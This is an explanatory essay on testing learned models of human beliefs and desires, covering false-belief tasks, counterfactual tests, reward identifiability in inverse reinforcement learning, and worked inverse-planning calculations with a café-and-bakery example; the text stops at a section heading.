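# Testing learned models of human mental states with held-out and counterfactual scenarios

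## What is tested, and what the tests compare

A mental-state model is a program that infers beliefs, desires or goals, usually with probabilities, from the recorded behaviour of a person or simulated agent. The record may be a walk across a campus, a video from a head-mounted camera or a written story. Psychologists use the term "theory of mind" for the corresponding human ability to attribute mental states to others and use them to explain and predict their behaviour. The term goes back to a 1978 article on chimpanzees by David Premack and Guy Woodruff.

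Developers can write such a program by hand, specifying how they think beliefs and desires lead to action, or they can train it on many recordings. It is harder to know what the parts of a trained program represent. For example, a developer may have labelled a number inside it "believes the café is open". That number is a mental-state variable, a part of the model that the developer wants to represent one belief, desire or goal. But the recordings don't contain beliefs, so they can't confirm the label, and the number may improve predictions while tracking something else, such as the time of day.

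The label matters because other software will rely on it in situations that the recordings did not contain. Li, Veerabadran and colleagues (2025), in *EgoToM*, envision digital assistants that follow the user's beliefs from moment to moment. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, propose to infer people's values from their judgments of an AI system by modelling what they believed the system did. Some of what such software needs to know will never show in behaviour. In an example from de Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, a person who has never had a scorpion in the bedroom still does not want one there.

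### From perception to action

Beliefs and desires are both about states of the world that may not be real. *Theories of Mind as Domain-Specific Languages of Thought* (2026) distinguishes them by time, with beliefs representing present states and desires representing future ones. Neither produces an action alone. Someone who wants coffee, for example, also needs a belief about where it is to decide where to go.

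The usual account links percepts, beliefs, desires and actions in a causal chain. *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing* (Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues, 2017) states this account precisely enough to compute with. A person perceives whatever is in their line of sight. The percept and the person's earlier beliefs produce an updated belief. Belief and desire then produce a plan, and the plan produces movements. On this account, something is a belief if percepts and earlier beliefs shape it and it shapes action.

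In their main example, a hungry student leaves an office on a campus where Korean, Lebanese and Mexican food trucks share two parking spots. The student sees the Korean truck close by, walks past it and around a building, finds the Lebanese truck on the far side, and turns back to the Korean one. The sixteen participants judged that the student liked Mexican food best and had probably expected the Mexican truck to be behind the building. A rule such as "people want what they walk towards" could not have produced this answer, because the Mexican truck appears nowhere in the scene.

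Baker and colleagues wrote their model by hand. In *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories*, Doering, Malladi and colleagues (2026) instead trained a neural network to infer the mental states of simulated pedestrians who move among 24 places in six categories, such as places to eat and places to attend class. For each prediction, the network receives ten earlier walks by the same pedestrian, five recent walks, and the current walk up to some point. It estimates how strongly the pedestrian prefers each place, the probability that the pedestrian believes it is open, and the probability that the pedestrian is heading there now. The belief estimates depend largely on differences between the earlier and recent walks. For example, a pedestrian who used to visit a place but has recently stopped may believe that it has closed.

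This design treats the goal as a separate step between the pedestrian's mental states and its walk. The simulated pedestrian first samples a kind of activity according to its preferences, then picks a destination of that kind from the places it believes are open, then walks there. The network follows the same order. Its last part predicts the destination from the estimated preferences and beliefs and the current walk. It doesn't receive the earlier walks, so they can affect the prediction only through the estimated preferences and beliefs.

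### The café and the bakery

A smaller case has the same parts. A street has a café close by that sells only coffee, and a bakery further on that sells both bread and coffee. A walker passes the café and goes to the bakery.

The walker may want coffee or bread, and may believe the café open or shut. That makes four combinations, and the walk counts heavily against only one of them, since somebody who wanted coffee and thought the café open had little reason to go on. Wanting coffee and believing the café shut leads to the bakery. So does wanting bread, whatever the walker believes about the café. (How far the walk should move the probabilities is a calculation with Bayes' rule.)

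Suppose also that the café is open, but last night's "closed" sign still hangs in the window. A walker who read the sign now falsely believes the café is closed. The recording of the walk shows the sign, but it may not show whether the walker looked at it.

### What the intended meaning requires

The intended meaning of a variable such as "believes the café is open" is what the developer wants it to stand for, including how behaviour should change when the variable changes.

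The variable has to respond to the right evidence. It should drop when the walker reads the sign, and stay the same when the walker passes the same sign while looking at a phone. It also has to change the predicted behaviour in a way that fits the walker's desire. Switching the belief from open to shut should send a coffee drinker on to the bakery, but make no difference to someone who wants bread. A variable that perfectly tracks the walker's reading of the sign but has no effect on the predicted destination doesn't represent a belief, because it only records what the walker perceived. A variable that changes the destination but responds to rain also fails to represent the belief.

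Both links must also hold outside the training data, on new streets and with new walkers. Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025) use multiplication to make a related point in *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models*. A program with a lookup table can return the same products as people do without having learned to multiply, and its answers can reveal this only if some questions fall outside the table. Hu and colleagues want to know whether language models attribute mental states by the same computation that people use. Most developers do not need the computation to be the same, because a mental-state variable can have its intended meaning in a program that works quite unlike a human observer, provided that its links to evidence and to action are right.

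No model can generalise without limit. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* derives bounds on what behavioural data alone can establish about how an agent will act in a new environment, assuming the agent acts on an internal model of the world. Some failures in new settings will therefore occur because the recorded behaviour contains too little information, and a better model would not prevent them.

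### The false-belief task

Psychologists faced a version of this problem when studying children. People's beliefs are usually true, so a child who correctly predicts where someone will look for a toy may be thinking about that person's belief or only about where the toy is. In 1983, Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner separated the two with a story in which a character has a false belief. *Does the autistic child have a "theory of mind"?* (Baron-Cohen, Leslie and Frith, 1985) adapted the story into the version most people now know.

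An experimenter uses two dolls, Sally and Anne, to act out a scene for a child. Sally puts a marble in her basket and leaves, and Anne moves the marble to her own box. When Sally comes back, the experimenter asks the child where Sally will look for the marble. The right answer is the basket, because Sally did not see the move. Two control questions, about where the marble really is and where it was at the beginning, rule out inattention and poor memory as causes of a wrong answer. Any test in which someone misses a change in the world and the right answer follows that person's outdated belief is a false-belief task.

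Every child in the study answered both control questions correctly. On the question about Sally, 23 of 27 typically developing preschoolers and 12 of 14 children with Down's syndrome were right in both trials, while 16 of 20 autistic children were wrong in both. The form of the errors makes the design useful to anyone testing a program. All 16 children pointed to the marble's real location, even in the second trial, when it was in the experimenter's pocket. They were therefore answering based on where the marble was, rather than guessing or favoring one side of the table.

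A correct answer is weaker evidence, because a simple rule can produce it. In the mirror test, an animal or child with a red dot on its forehead sees its reflection and passes by touching its own head. Hu and colleagues imagine an engineer who programs a robot to raise its arm to its forehead whenever a red dot comes into view. The robot passes, but this doesn't show that it recognises itself. Similarly, a program that just names the first location in the marble story will always be right about where Sally will look.

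### Where the correct answers come from

The experimenters know the right answer in the marble story because they wrote it. For recorded behaviour, developers have to establish what the person believed, which they can do in three ways.

One way to obtain known mental states for a test is to simulate the person. The programmer gives a simulated agent its beliefs and desires and so knows them exactly; this is simulator truth. Doering and colleagues use it because real movement data carry no labels for beliefs or desires, and without labels nobody can distinguish a model that infers a belief from one that has picked up something merely correlated with it. Their simulated pedestrians are simpler than real ones. They never change a belief during a walk, have one destination each time, take close to the shortest route, and believe at most five of the 24 places are closed. A real pedestrian may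 dawdle, read a sign halfway down the street, or remember an errand. Success with simulated pedestrians shows that the model can recover mental states from agents that behave as its developers assumed, which is useful but limited evidence about real people.

Developers can also compare a model's inferences with people's judgments. Baker and colleagues had participants rate on seven-point scales how much the student liked each truck and what the student had expected to find, then compared the model with the average ratings. Averages hide how much people disagree. Judgments can also depend on details of the scene. In this experiment, small changes in layout hardly affected judgments of desire but did change judgments of belief. Even when observers agree, they can all be wrong. Baker and colleagues suggest that people may think others plan more rationally than they actually do. A model that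 matches human judgments captures what people infer about someone's mental state, which may differ from that person's actual mental state.

The remaining source is what the person did next. Li and colleagues built their questions this way from Ego4D, a large collection of videos from cameras worn during everyday tasks. They gave a language model, GPT-4 Turbo, a written narration of a whole clip and had it choose a moment, summarise what the wearer did afterwards, and state the belief that led to those actions. The wrong options came only from the narration up to that moment. The researchers then screened the questions by hand.

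The later video shows what happened, so it gives a fairly solid standard for questions about actions. The standard is weaker for beliefs because one action can have several causes. In de Font-Reaulx's example, a shopper who takes a can of anchovies may want anchovies, or may want tuna and have misread the label. A sample answer that Li and colleagues wrote for GPT-4 Turbo has the same problem. Someone picks up scissors, trims a thread and passes it through a needle, and the stated belief is that the thread was too thick for the eye, but a frayed end would explain the trimming just as well. The researchers acknowledge that a wearer can reasonably hold several beliefs at once and that their division of beliefs into true and false is sometimes "rigid". Four people who tried a subset of the questions chose the official answer 70% of the time for beliefs and 77% for next actions, where guessing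 would give 25%. It is unclear how much of the shortfall comes from human error and how much from the official answers.

Suppose the walker reaches the bakery and orders only bread. The order is good evidence of what the walker wanted, but almost no evidence of whether the walker thought the café was open.

### Three meanings of "counterfactual"

Researchers in this field use "counterfactual" for three different operations, and a result for one is easily mistaken for a result for another. (Li and colleagues add a further use, for the wrong options in their multiple-choice questions.)

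An altered scenario is a copy of a scene or story with one fact changed, so that the tester knows whether and how the right answer should change. If Sally watches through the window while Anne moves the marble, the answer changes from the basket to the box, and the program that always names the first location fails. In the café case, a developer might remove the sign from the window and leave the rest of the video unchanged. The model processes the new scene from the beginning, so the test covers every step from perception to the final answer, but it cannot by itself show which step failed.

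In an intervention, the developer sets one variable inside the model to a chosen value, keeps the scene and the other inputs fixed, and recomputes what follows. Doering and colleagues mark the pedestrian's actual destination as "believed closed" and run the last part of the network again, with the estimated preferences and the observed stretch of the walk unchanged. If the variable's label is accurate, that destination should become less probable. This tests the link from belief to action. It does not test whether the variable responds to the right evidence, because the developer has overwritten the value that the evidence produced.

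The third operation is to simulate behaviour that nobody has performed. It needs a forward model, the part that predicts actions from given beliefs and desires. A developer could specify a walker who wants coffee and believes that the café and the bakery are both shut, generate the walk, then check whether the mental-state model infers those beliefs from the walk.

Doering and colleagues distinguish simulation from intervention. In the café example, a recording might stop just after the walker has passed the café. An intervention sets the walker's belief to "shut", leaves the half-finished walk as it was, and predicts where this walker will go now. But a walker who had believed the café was shut from the start might have taken another street and never passed it, and producing that walk requires a simulation that begins before the first step.

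## Why accurate prediction leaves the meaning of the variables open

In the café example, two explanations predict the same walk to the bakery: the walker wants bread, or wants coffee and believes that the café is shut. They also predict the same walk tomorrow if the "closed" sign is still in the window, and the same walk on any other street with the same layout and sign. A program that has learned the wrong explanation will therefore predict all these walks as well as one that has learned the right explanation.

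More recordings of the same kind do not help. Under Bayes' rule, the odds between two explanations change only by the ratio of the probabilities that they gave to the observed behaviour:

odds after the walk = odds before the walk × P(walk | wants bread) / P(walk | wants coffee, believes café shut)

If both explanations make the walk equally probable, the likelihood ratio is 1. A developer who starts out thinking bread is three times as likely as coffee should still think so after observing a thousand such walks.

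The two explanations lead to different predictions once the walker learns that the café is open, for instance by seeing a friend come out with a cup. A walker who wanted coffee will now go in, while one who wanted bread will walk on. This one walk therefore gives the developer more evidence about which explanation is right than the previous thousand did.

It also helps to know what the walker could see. If the walker passed the sign without looking at it, the coffee explanation becomes less likely. But this assumes that the walker had no other source for the belief, and the walker may have read the sign the day before. If the walker did look at the sign, the developer has to assume that the walker took it in and believed it.

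### Splitting behaviour into a planner and a reward

The two café explanations at least disagree somewhere. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, construct explanations that agree in every possible situation. They describe a person with three objects:

- The policy π gives the person's action in each situation.
- The reward function R gives a number between −1 and 1 for each action in each situation, and represents what the person wants.
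- The planner p turns a reward function into a policy. It contains everything else about the person, including habits, biases and false beliefs.

A planner and a reward function together explain the behaviour if

p(R) = π.

In these terms, the mistaken coffee drinker has a reward function that favours coffee and a planner that treats the café as shut.

Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer knows the person's policy π completely and so can predict every action. The observer still can't tell from behaviour alone what the person wants, because any reward function fits the behaviour perfectly when paired with a planner that returns π whatever reward function it is given.

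A planner that ignores its input may look like a mathematician's trick. The following pair is harder to dismiss. For any planner p, define the reversed planner −p as the one that treats every reward function as its negative, so that (−p)(R) = p(−R). Then

(−p)(−R) = p(−(−R)) = p(R) = π.

If p is rational and R represents a liking for bread, then −R represents an equally strong dislike of bread, and −p always chooses what is worst by the walker's own standards. A walker who likes bread and plans with p will therefore go to get it, and so will a walker who dislikes bread and plans with −p. The two will still behave identically if a developer tells them that the café is open or moves the bakery across town. But an assistant that acts on the inferred desire would bring bread to the first walker and keep it away from the second.

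Armstrong and Mindermann show that preferring the simpler explanation does not solve the problem. They measure the simplicity of a pair, made up of a planner and a reward function, by the length of the shortest computer program that generates it. For any pair that fits the behaviour, running the planner on the reward function produces the policy. A few more instructions then turn the policy into a degenerate pair, such as a planner that ignores its input together with a reward of zero everywhere. No pair that fits can therefore be much simpler than the degenerate ones. Reversing a pair takes little more than two minus signs, so a sensible pair and its reverse have nearly the same complexity. These results hold for any programming language that can express such operations briefly, and the main ones still hold when the measure also counts running time.

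Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture, on weaker grounds, that the pair people would find reasonable is considerably more complex than the degenerate ones. They argue that a reasonable pair has to specify human biases in detail. In one experiment, for example, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected what they would pay for goods, apparently more so for chocolate than for wine. They add that judgments of what is rational vary between cultures and even within one person. The reasonable pair is therefore likely to be complex, but so is human behaviour, and the shortest program that generates that behaviour might well use the person's actual desires and biases to do it. A preference for simplicity might then lead to something close to the right pair. The result about reversed pairs does not depend on the conjecture, and it is enough to show that simplicity cannot reliably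 tell a desire from its opposite.

People nevertheless routinely attribute desires to one another, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions not learned from observation, and call these "normative assumptions". Developers of mental-state models also make such assumptions, most commonly that people choose roughly sensible means to their ends. A strong prior of this kind rules out the walker who hates bread. Labelled mental states from a simulator also rule out that walker, if real people resemble the simulated ones.

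### When the assumed planner is wrong

An assumption about planning can itself be false, and training may then hide the error in the mental-state variables. Steinhardt, in *Latent Variables and Model Mis-Specification*, explains how. Let x be the recorded situation, y the action and z an unobserved variable such as a desire. The model's prediction adds up over all the values that z might have:

P(y | x) = Σ P(y, z | x), summed over z.

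Training compares only the left-hand side with the data. If some setting of the model's parameters matches the true process, then under certain technical conditions training on enough data will find it, and the inferred z will be correct. A model is mis-specified if no setting matches. Training still finds the setting that predicts best, but z may take whatever values compensate for what the model leaves out.

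In Steinhardt's example, shoppers buy cold drinks on warm days, but the data do not include the temperature. A model of their preferences may attribute the purchases to another recorded variable that varies with temperature. It may also represent shoppers as nearly indifferent between drinks, so that their changing choices count as noise. Both explanations are wrong, and more data from the same shops would not correct them. The problem therefore differs from overfitting, in which a model fits noise because it has too little data.

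In *Model Mis-specification and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Steinhardt and Evans apply the point to inferring preferences from behaviour. They imagine someone who does a boring task for 99 days to reach an important goal on day 100. A model in which the person enjoys boring tasks predicts correctly on 99% of the days. A model that includes the goal could reach 100%, but a few small mistakes about how the person pursues it would bring its accuracy below 99%. Choosing the model with the better score would then mean attributing the wrong desire to the person. The mistake becomes visible when a shortcut to the goal opens up, because the person takes it and the first model predicts that they will keep doing the task.

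Recordings often end before they show the person's goal. A company's logs may show a student reading course notes online most days, but not the exam, which takes place in a hall, or the internship that the grade leads to. In a note on the post, Rohin Shah observes that this problem would disappear if one had the person's entire policy. That would solve the problem of short recordings, but Armstrong and Mindermann's observer had the same complete knowledge and still could not tell a desire from its opposite.

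Steinhardt and Evans also computed a case in which the model's assumption about how a person plans is wrong. Alice has nine days to finish a task. Working lowers her utility by 1 unit, finishing brings an unknown reward, and delay lowers her utility by almost nothing. She waits until the last day. A rational agent would do the task on the first day or never, so after six days of waiting, a model that assumes rationality with some random error assigns a very high probability to the task being worth less to her than the effort. A second model, which allows for the possibility that Alice gives too much weight to the immediate future, as procrastinators do, never assigns a high probability to that conclusion. The two models used the same observations and differed only in their assumptions about planning.

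### How much a known planner settles

Inverse reinforcement learning methods infer reward functions from behaviour. They start by assuming a planner, usually one that is either rational or "noisily rational", which means it takes better actions more often than worse ones.

Suppose first that the assumed planner is correct. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, characterise the ambiguity that remains. For a noisily rational planner, behaviour cannot reveal two kinds of difference between reward functions. One is potential shaping:

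R₂(s, a, s′) = R₁(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

In this formula, s is the current situation, a is the action, s′ is the next situation and γ is the discount factor, which makes later rewards count for less. The function Φ assigns a bonus to each situation, which the person gains on arriving and loses on leaving. Over a long walk the bonuses cancel, apart from a term that depends only on the starting point, so the ranking of possible walks stays the same.

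The other difference concerns uncertain outcomes. Suppose the bakery's oven fails on half of all mornings, and customers find out only when they arrive. One walker values fresh bread at 10 and an empty shelf at 0, while another values the visit at 5 either way. Both value coffee at 7. A trip to the bakery is worth 5 on average to each of them, so they choose between the shops in the same way. Once the baker repairs the oven, the trip is worth 10 to the first walker, who starts to favour the bakery, while the second still favours the café.

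Skalse and Abate prove that this ambiguity is harmless if the developer uses the learned reward in the environment where the program learned it, but in a new environment it may not be. They cite a 2021 result by Haoyang Cao and colleagues that combining behaviour from several environments reduces the ambiguity, just as a recording from after the repair would distinguish the two walkers. This works only if the person wants the same things in every environment and the developer knows the planner. Armstrong and Mindermann accept that enough environments can reveal what a perfectly rational agent wants, up to unimportant differences of scale, but show that this fails when the agent's rationality is unknown.

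Even a small error in the assumed planner can make the inferred reward unreliable. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) measures the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means that they rank all policies in the same order and 0.5 means that they are almost unrelated. For a very wide class of planners, any error in the assumed discount factor, however small, removes any guarantee that the inferred reward is less than 0.5 away from the true one. The same is true of any error in the assumed transition function, which gives the probable results of each action, but errors in the assumed amount of noise do no harm.

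The result about the transition function matters most for mental-state models. People plan with the outcomes they expect, so someone with a false belief about what an action leads to is in effect planning with a different transition function. A program that models the walker as knowing the café is open, when the walker thinks it is shut, uses the wrong transition function for the walker's planning.

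These worst-case results show that some reward functions would lead to a large error, but not how often people have such reward functions. A post about an earlier paper in the same line of work, *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, reports a more positive result. A method that assumes noisy rationality still learns a reward function with the same best policies as the true one if the person takes every action at least occasionally and the best ones most often. The post also reports that assumptions about the true reward change the negative results very little. *Quantifying the Sensitivity*, however, suggests that restricting the set of possible rewards might avoid some of the negative results, if the developer can be sure that the true reward is in the set.

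Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) are more optimistic in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*. They also find that a tiny error in the model of the person can ruin the inference, but their construction changes the person's behaviour at precisely the actions in the dataset, which they consider unlikely in practice. Under a smoothness condition on how behaviour depends on the reward, they prove that the expected squared error in the reward is at most proportional to the error in the model of behaviour. They then recorded ten people playing Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft on a pad. Players tended not to allow properly for gravity and crashed short of the pad. As the researchers moved their model from near-optimal play towards how these people played, its estimate of the goal improved steadily.

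The experiment supports the view that better models of people give better inferences, but it tested that view in a favourable setting. Hong and colleagues assume that only one reward function fits the data best. In the game, the unknown reward was a single number, the horizontal position of the pad, so the program could not have inferred that a player enjoyed crashing. This setup excluded most rival explanations. A developer who infers beliefs and desires together has many more to consider.

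Known desires can make beliefs easier to infer. In *Where Do You Think You're Going?* (2018), Reddy, Dragan and Levine estimated people's false beliefs about how a system responds to its controls. They gave people tasks with known goals and looked for beliefs that would make their actions sensible. With only one task, any actions can be explained by assuming the person believes that every action leads straight to the goal. Reddy and colleagues therefore used several tasks with different goals, and a prior that keeps the inferred beliefs close to how the system really works. In a simulated grid world, the extra tasks and the prior each made the inferred beliefs more accurate. The method assumes that people pursue the goals they were given, plan almost optimally given their beliefs, and do not change those beliefs along the way. Reddy and colleagues found that it was usually too difficult to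 learn the right beliefs without known goals.

### Choosing cases that separate the explanations

Steinhardt proposes judging an unobserved variable by whether it supports good predictions in a wide variety of situations, including ones that did not occur. To choose test situations, the developer should list the explanations that fit the training data, work out what each predicts in a candidate case, and keep the cases where the predictions differ. A thousand new streets with the same sign would add nothing, because the explanations would make the same predictions for all of them.

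For the café, it is worth adding a third explanation, that the walker goes to the bakery's address out of habit.

| Case | Wants bread | Wants coffee, believes café shut | Habit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original street with the sign | Bakery | Bakery | Bakery |
| Walker learns that the café is open | Bakery | Café | Bakery |
| Walker learns that the bakery has no bread today | Stays away | Bakery | Bakery |
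| Walker learns that the bakery has moved | New address | New address | Old address |

No single case in the table distinguishes all three explanations, but any two of the last three cases do. For example, if the walker stops at the café after learning that it is open, only the coffee explanation fits.

The developer should also report a separate score for the cases where the two interpretations predict different behavior. Suppose a test contains 1,000 walks by people who want coffee, and in ten of them the walker knows that the café is open. A program that has learned "wants bread" will get those ten wrong and still score 99% overall.

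Knowing one mental state often makes a case much more informative about another. In a poker example from Armstrong and Mindermann, Alice has a very strong hand, Bob bets with great confidence, and Alice calls. She may want his money and judge from the cards that she will probably win, or she may want to charm him by losing and judge from his confidence that she will probably lose. Armstrong and Mindermann write both versions of Alice as short programs. Each contains a variable named for her probability of winning, but one program calculates it from the cards and the other from Bob's behaviour. Reading the programs would reveal what Alice wants only if the variable names can be trusted. Another way to find out is to watch her play when she knows Bob's cards. Her belief about who will win is then fixed, and if she plays sensibly, she calls with a winning hand only if she wants the money.

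We still have to assume that Alice plays sensibly, because an Alice who always defeats her own purposes would match either version in every game. Steinhardt and Evans give a more realistic example of explanations that we may never be able to tell apart from behaviour. Bob has smoked for years and would continue even if a fully effective treatment existed, perhaps because he is in denial about the harm or expects to relapse. The theory that he values smoking predicts his behaviour in a wide range of situations, but Steinhardt and Evans think an assistant should not offer him cigarettes. A developer who wants a variable to represent what Bob values, and not just what he will do, needs other evidence, such as what he chooses after long reflection, and a reason to trust it.

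## Computing the expected answers by inverse planning

If someone walks past the café to the bakery, a mental-state model should become more confident that they want bread. Inverse planning calculates how much the confidence should rise, which gives a developer a number to compare with the learned model's answer. It applies Bayes' rule to a model of planning to infer which beliefs and desires would make the observed actions sensible. If the developer also wrote the simulated walkers, the calculation can use the same priors and planner that produced the walks, and its answers are exact. With real people, the developer has to assume the priors and the planner, and the answers depend on those assumptions.

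### From candidates to probabilities

The developer lists the candidate combinations of a belief b and a desire d, and gives each a prior probability P(b, d). For each combination, a planning program works out Q(s, a). This is the total payoff, after costs, that someone with that belief and desire would expect from taking action a in situation s and choosing sensibly afterwards. People do not always choose the action with the highest value, so the next step turns the values into probabilities:

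P(a | s, b, d) = exp(βQ(s, a)) / Σ exp(βQ(s, a′)), summed over all available actions a′.

Bayes' rule then gives

P(b, d | s, a) ∝ P(a | s, b, d) × P(b, d),

where ∝ means "proportional to". Dividing each product by the sum of all the products makes the results add up to 1. For a longer recording, the developer multiplies in the probability of each further action before dividing.

The parameter β sets how reliably the person picks better actions. At β = 0 all actions are equally likely, so nothing about the person can be inferred from their behaviour. At very high β the person almost always takes the best action, so a single odd step can rule out an explanation. With two actions, the odds in favour of the better one are exp(β × the difference in value). Doubling β has the same effect as doubling every reward and penalty, so a developer has to fix either β or the scale of the rewards and penalties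 before estimating the other.

### The walk to the bakery

Suppose the bakery's coffee machine has broken down and the walker knows it, so the café offers only coffee and the bakery only bread. The developer thinks 70% of walkers want coffee and 30% want bread. Whatever they want, 90% believe the café is open and 10% believe it is shut. Getting the wanted item is worth 3, getting the other item is worth 1, and finding the café shut is worth 0. Walking to the café subtracts 1 from this value, and walking to the bakery subtracts 2. β is set to 1.

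A coffee drinker who believes the café is open expects 3 − 1 = 2 from the café and 1 − 2 = −1 from the bakery. The probability of choosing the bakery is therefore e⁻¹ / (e⁻¹ + e²) = 0.047. The same calculation gives the other rows.

| Desire, belief about café | Prior | Value of café | Value of bakery | P(bakery) | After the walk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coffee, open | 0.63 | 2 | −1 | 0.047 | 0.103 |
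| Coffee, shut | 0.07 | −1 | −1 | 0.500 | 0.121 |
| Bread, open | 0.27 | 0 | 1 | 0.731 | 0.684 |
| Bread, shut | 0.03 | −1 | 1 | 0.881 | 0.092 |

Multiplying each prior by P(bakery) gives four products that add up to 0.289, the prior probability of a walk to the bakery. Dividing each product by that sum gives the last column. The probability of "wants bread" rises from 0.3 to about 0.78, and that of "believes shut" from 0.1 to about 0.21.

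The desire and the belief were independent before the walk but are dependent after it. If the developer finds out that the walker wanted coffee, the probability of "believes shut" rises from 0.21 to 0.54, because that belief would explain the longer walk. If the walker wanted bread, it falls to 0.12. A model that reports only one number for each variable omits this dependence.

If the walker is more reliable, with β = 3, the same walk raises the probability of "wants bread" to 0.89. A walker who does want coffee then almost certainly believed the café was shut.

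To predict the next walk, the developer averages the P(bakery) column using the new probabilities as weights. If the walker's desire and belief stay the same, the chance of the bakery is about 0.65. If somebody instead tells the walker that the café is open, the developer keeps what they inferred about the desire from the walk, sets the belief to "open" in every row, and gets a chance of about 0.58.

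Telling the walker that the café is open is different from discovering that the walker had believed it was open all along. The discovery changes the explanation of the first walk. It raises the probability that the walker wants bread to 0.87, so the probability that the walker goes to the bakery next time is 0.64. A program that gives the same answer in both cases fails to distinguish a change in the walker's belief from new evidence about what the walker already believed.

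### Checking the shifts

A test can check how the predictions change with the evidence, even though no recording shows whether 0.21 was the right probability for this walker's belief. A program that has only learned that people return to the same shop might also predict the bakery with probability 0.65, but it would still predict 0.65 after the walker hears that the café is open.

A developer who compared the choices of informed and uninformed walkers would need almost 800 walks in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the drop from 0.65 to 0.58 at the usual 5% significance level. Comparing the learned model's probabilities directly with the calculated ones takes much less work. The developer could also pick walkers for whom the shift is larger. A coffee drinker who believes the café is shut goes to the bakery half the time, but only 5% of the time after hearing that it is open, and about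 twenty walks in each group would be enough to detect that drop.

For a single case, the calculated probability is a better standard than the simulated walker's actual goal. Suppose the walker did want bread, and a learned model that has seen only this walk puts the probability of that at 0.99. This is closer to the truth than the calculated 0.78, but the model is overconfident, because 22% of the simulated walkers who go to the bakery want coffee.

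### Beliefs that depend on what the person saw

The table treats each walker as certain that the café is open or certain that it is shut. Real beliefs come in degrees, so the calculation has two layers of probability. The walker may think the café 67% likely to be shut, and the observer may be 90% sure that the walker thinks so.

When the walker makes an observation o, such as reading the sign, the belief changes by Bayes' rule too:

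new belief in s ∝ P(o | s) × old belief in s.

Suppose staff hang up the "closed" sign on 90% of the days when the café is shut, and forget to take it down on 5% of the days when it is open. A walker who thinks there is a 10% chance that the café is shut should raise that to 67% after reading the sign. If the walker wants coffee, the expected value of going to the café is then a third of 3, minus 1 for the walk, which is 0. That is still higher than the bakery's −1, so this walker heads for the café 73% of the time. A test would mark a correct model wrong if its expected answer were that anyone who thinks the café is "probably shut" goes elsewhere.

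In the 2017 food-truck model, Baker and colleagues put these parts together. For a single step, the probability of an explanation is proportional to the product of

- the prior probability of the situation, the earlier belief and the desire
- the probability of what the person sees in that situation
- the probability of the new belief given the earlier one and what the person saw
- the probability of the action given the new belief and the desire.

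The model assumes that people notice everything in their line of sight, so it would infer that the walker with the phone had read the sign. To cover that case, a developer has to add "looked" and "did not look" to the list of candidates.

Planning with uncertain beliefs also explains why people go and look. In the food-truck example, the student walks around the building because the Mexican truck may be there, and the model predicts this without a separate desire for information. If the wall had a window close to the student, the model would sometimes predict that the student would walk to the window first.

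### Comparisons with people's judgments

In *Action understanding as inverse planning*, Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009) tested the method only on goals, with agents who knew their whole surroundings. Participants watched a dot, described to them as an intelligent alien, move through a small maze with a wall in it. In two of the experiments, the maze had three marked goals, and participants rated how likely the alien was to be pursuing each one, either when the animation paused or, looking back, at an earlier moment. In a third, participants saw up to four paths by the same alien and judged which of two routes it would take from a new starting point.

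The researchers compared three versions of inverse planning, which differed in the goals they allowed. They also tried a simple rule that the goal is whatever the dot last moved towards. The table shows how well each one correlates with the average ratings, where 1 would be a perfect match.

| Task | Participants | One fixed goal | Goal can change | Goal with a stop on the way | Latest movement |
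|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal at the pause | 16 | 0.82 | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.96 |
| Goal at an earlier moment | 16 | 0.57 | 0.95 | 0.58 | 0.91 |
| Route from a new start | 23 | −0.03 | 0.54 | 0.96 | 0.54 |

In the first task, the simple rule did almost as well as the best planning model (overall correlations of 0.96 and 0.97), because most paths pointed clearly at one goal. Their predictions differed in a few cases where the dot went around the wall even though the wall had a gap. The dot's latest movement then fitted goals A and B equally well, and the rule rated them about equal. People rated A nearly twice as likely, since a dot heading for B would have gone through the gap. A developer who looked only at the overall correlations would miss this difference.

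An unexpectedly low fitted β can be a sign that the developer has left out a hypothesis. In the first task, the fixed-goal model matched people best at β = 0.5 and the changing-goal model at β = 2. The fixed-goal model could not represent a change of mind, so it treated detours as noise, which lowered its best-fitting β.

No version was best in every experiment, but in each experiment the version that gave the highest probability to the full set of animations also best matched the participants' judgments. A developer without human ratings could use this probability to choose between kinds of goal.

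In 2017 Baker and colleagues extended the comparison to beliefs, using the sixteen participants' ratings of the food-truck scenes. In a second experiment, 176 people recruited online saw only an agent's path and had to infer where three food carts stood. They knew that the agent liked Afghani food best, then Burmese, then Colombian, and that the Afghani and Burmese carts might be closed. One agent looked at the north spot, walked to the west spot, and came back north to eat. People and the model both placed the Burmese cart in the north and the Afghani cart, which must have been closed, in the west. If the west spot had held the Colombian cart, the agent would have gone on to search the east.

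| Model | Desires | Beliefs | Location of carts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full inverse planning | 0.91 | 0.78 | 0.91 |
| Agent always knows the true state | 0.72 | −0.02 | 0.63 |
| Walking costs nothing | 0.75 | 0.10 | 0.46 |
| Weighted motion cues | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.61 |

Removing the penalty for walking ruined the belief judgments. Without that penalty, a trip around the building is weak evidence of what the student expected to find there.

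The motion cues matched people's belief ratings as well as the full model did, even though they don't represent beliefs. The researchers had fitted the cues' weights directly to the ratings, and most of the predictions fell into two clusters with little variation inside them. In the second experiment, the cues needed 48 new weights and still did worse, whereas the planning model kept the same structure. A high correlation with belief ratings in one set of scenes is therefore weak evidence that a model contains a belief variable.

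The food-truck correlations also cover only 73 of the 78 scenes. The researchers left out five in which no rational agent would have behaved as shown, so the results give little evidence of how well the method handles behaviour that looks irrational.

### Mistaken and short-sighted planners

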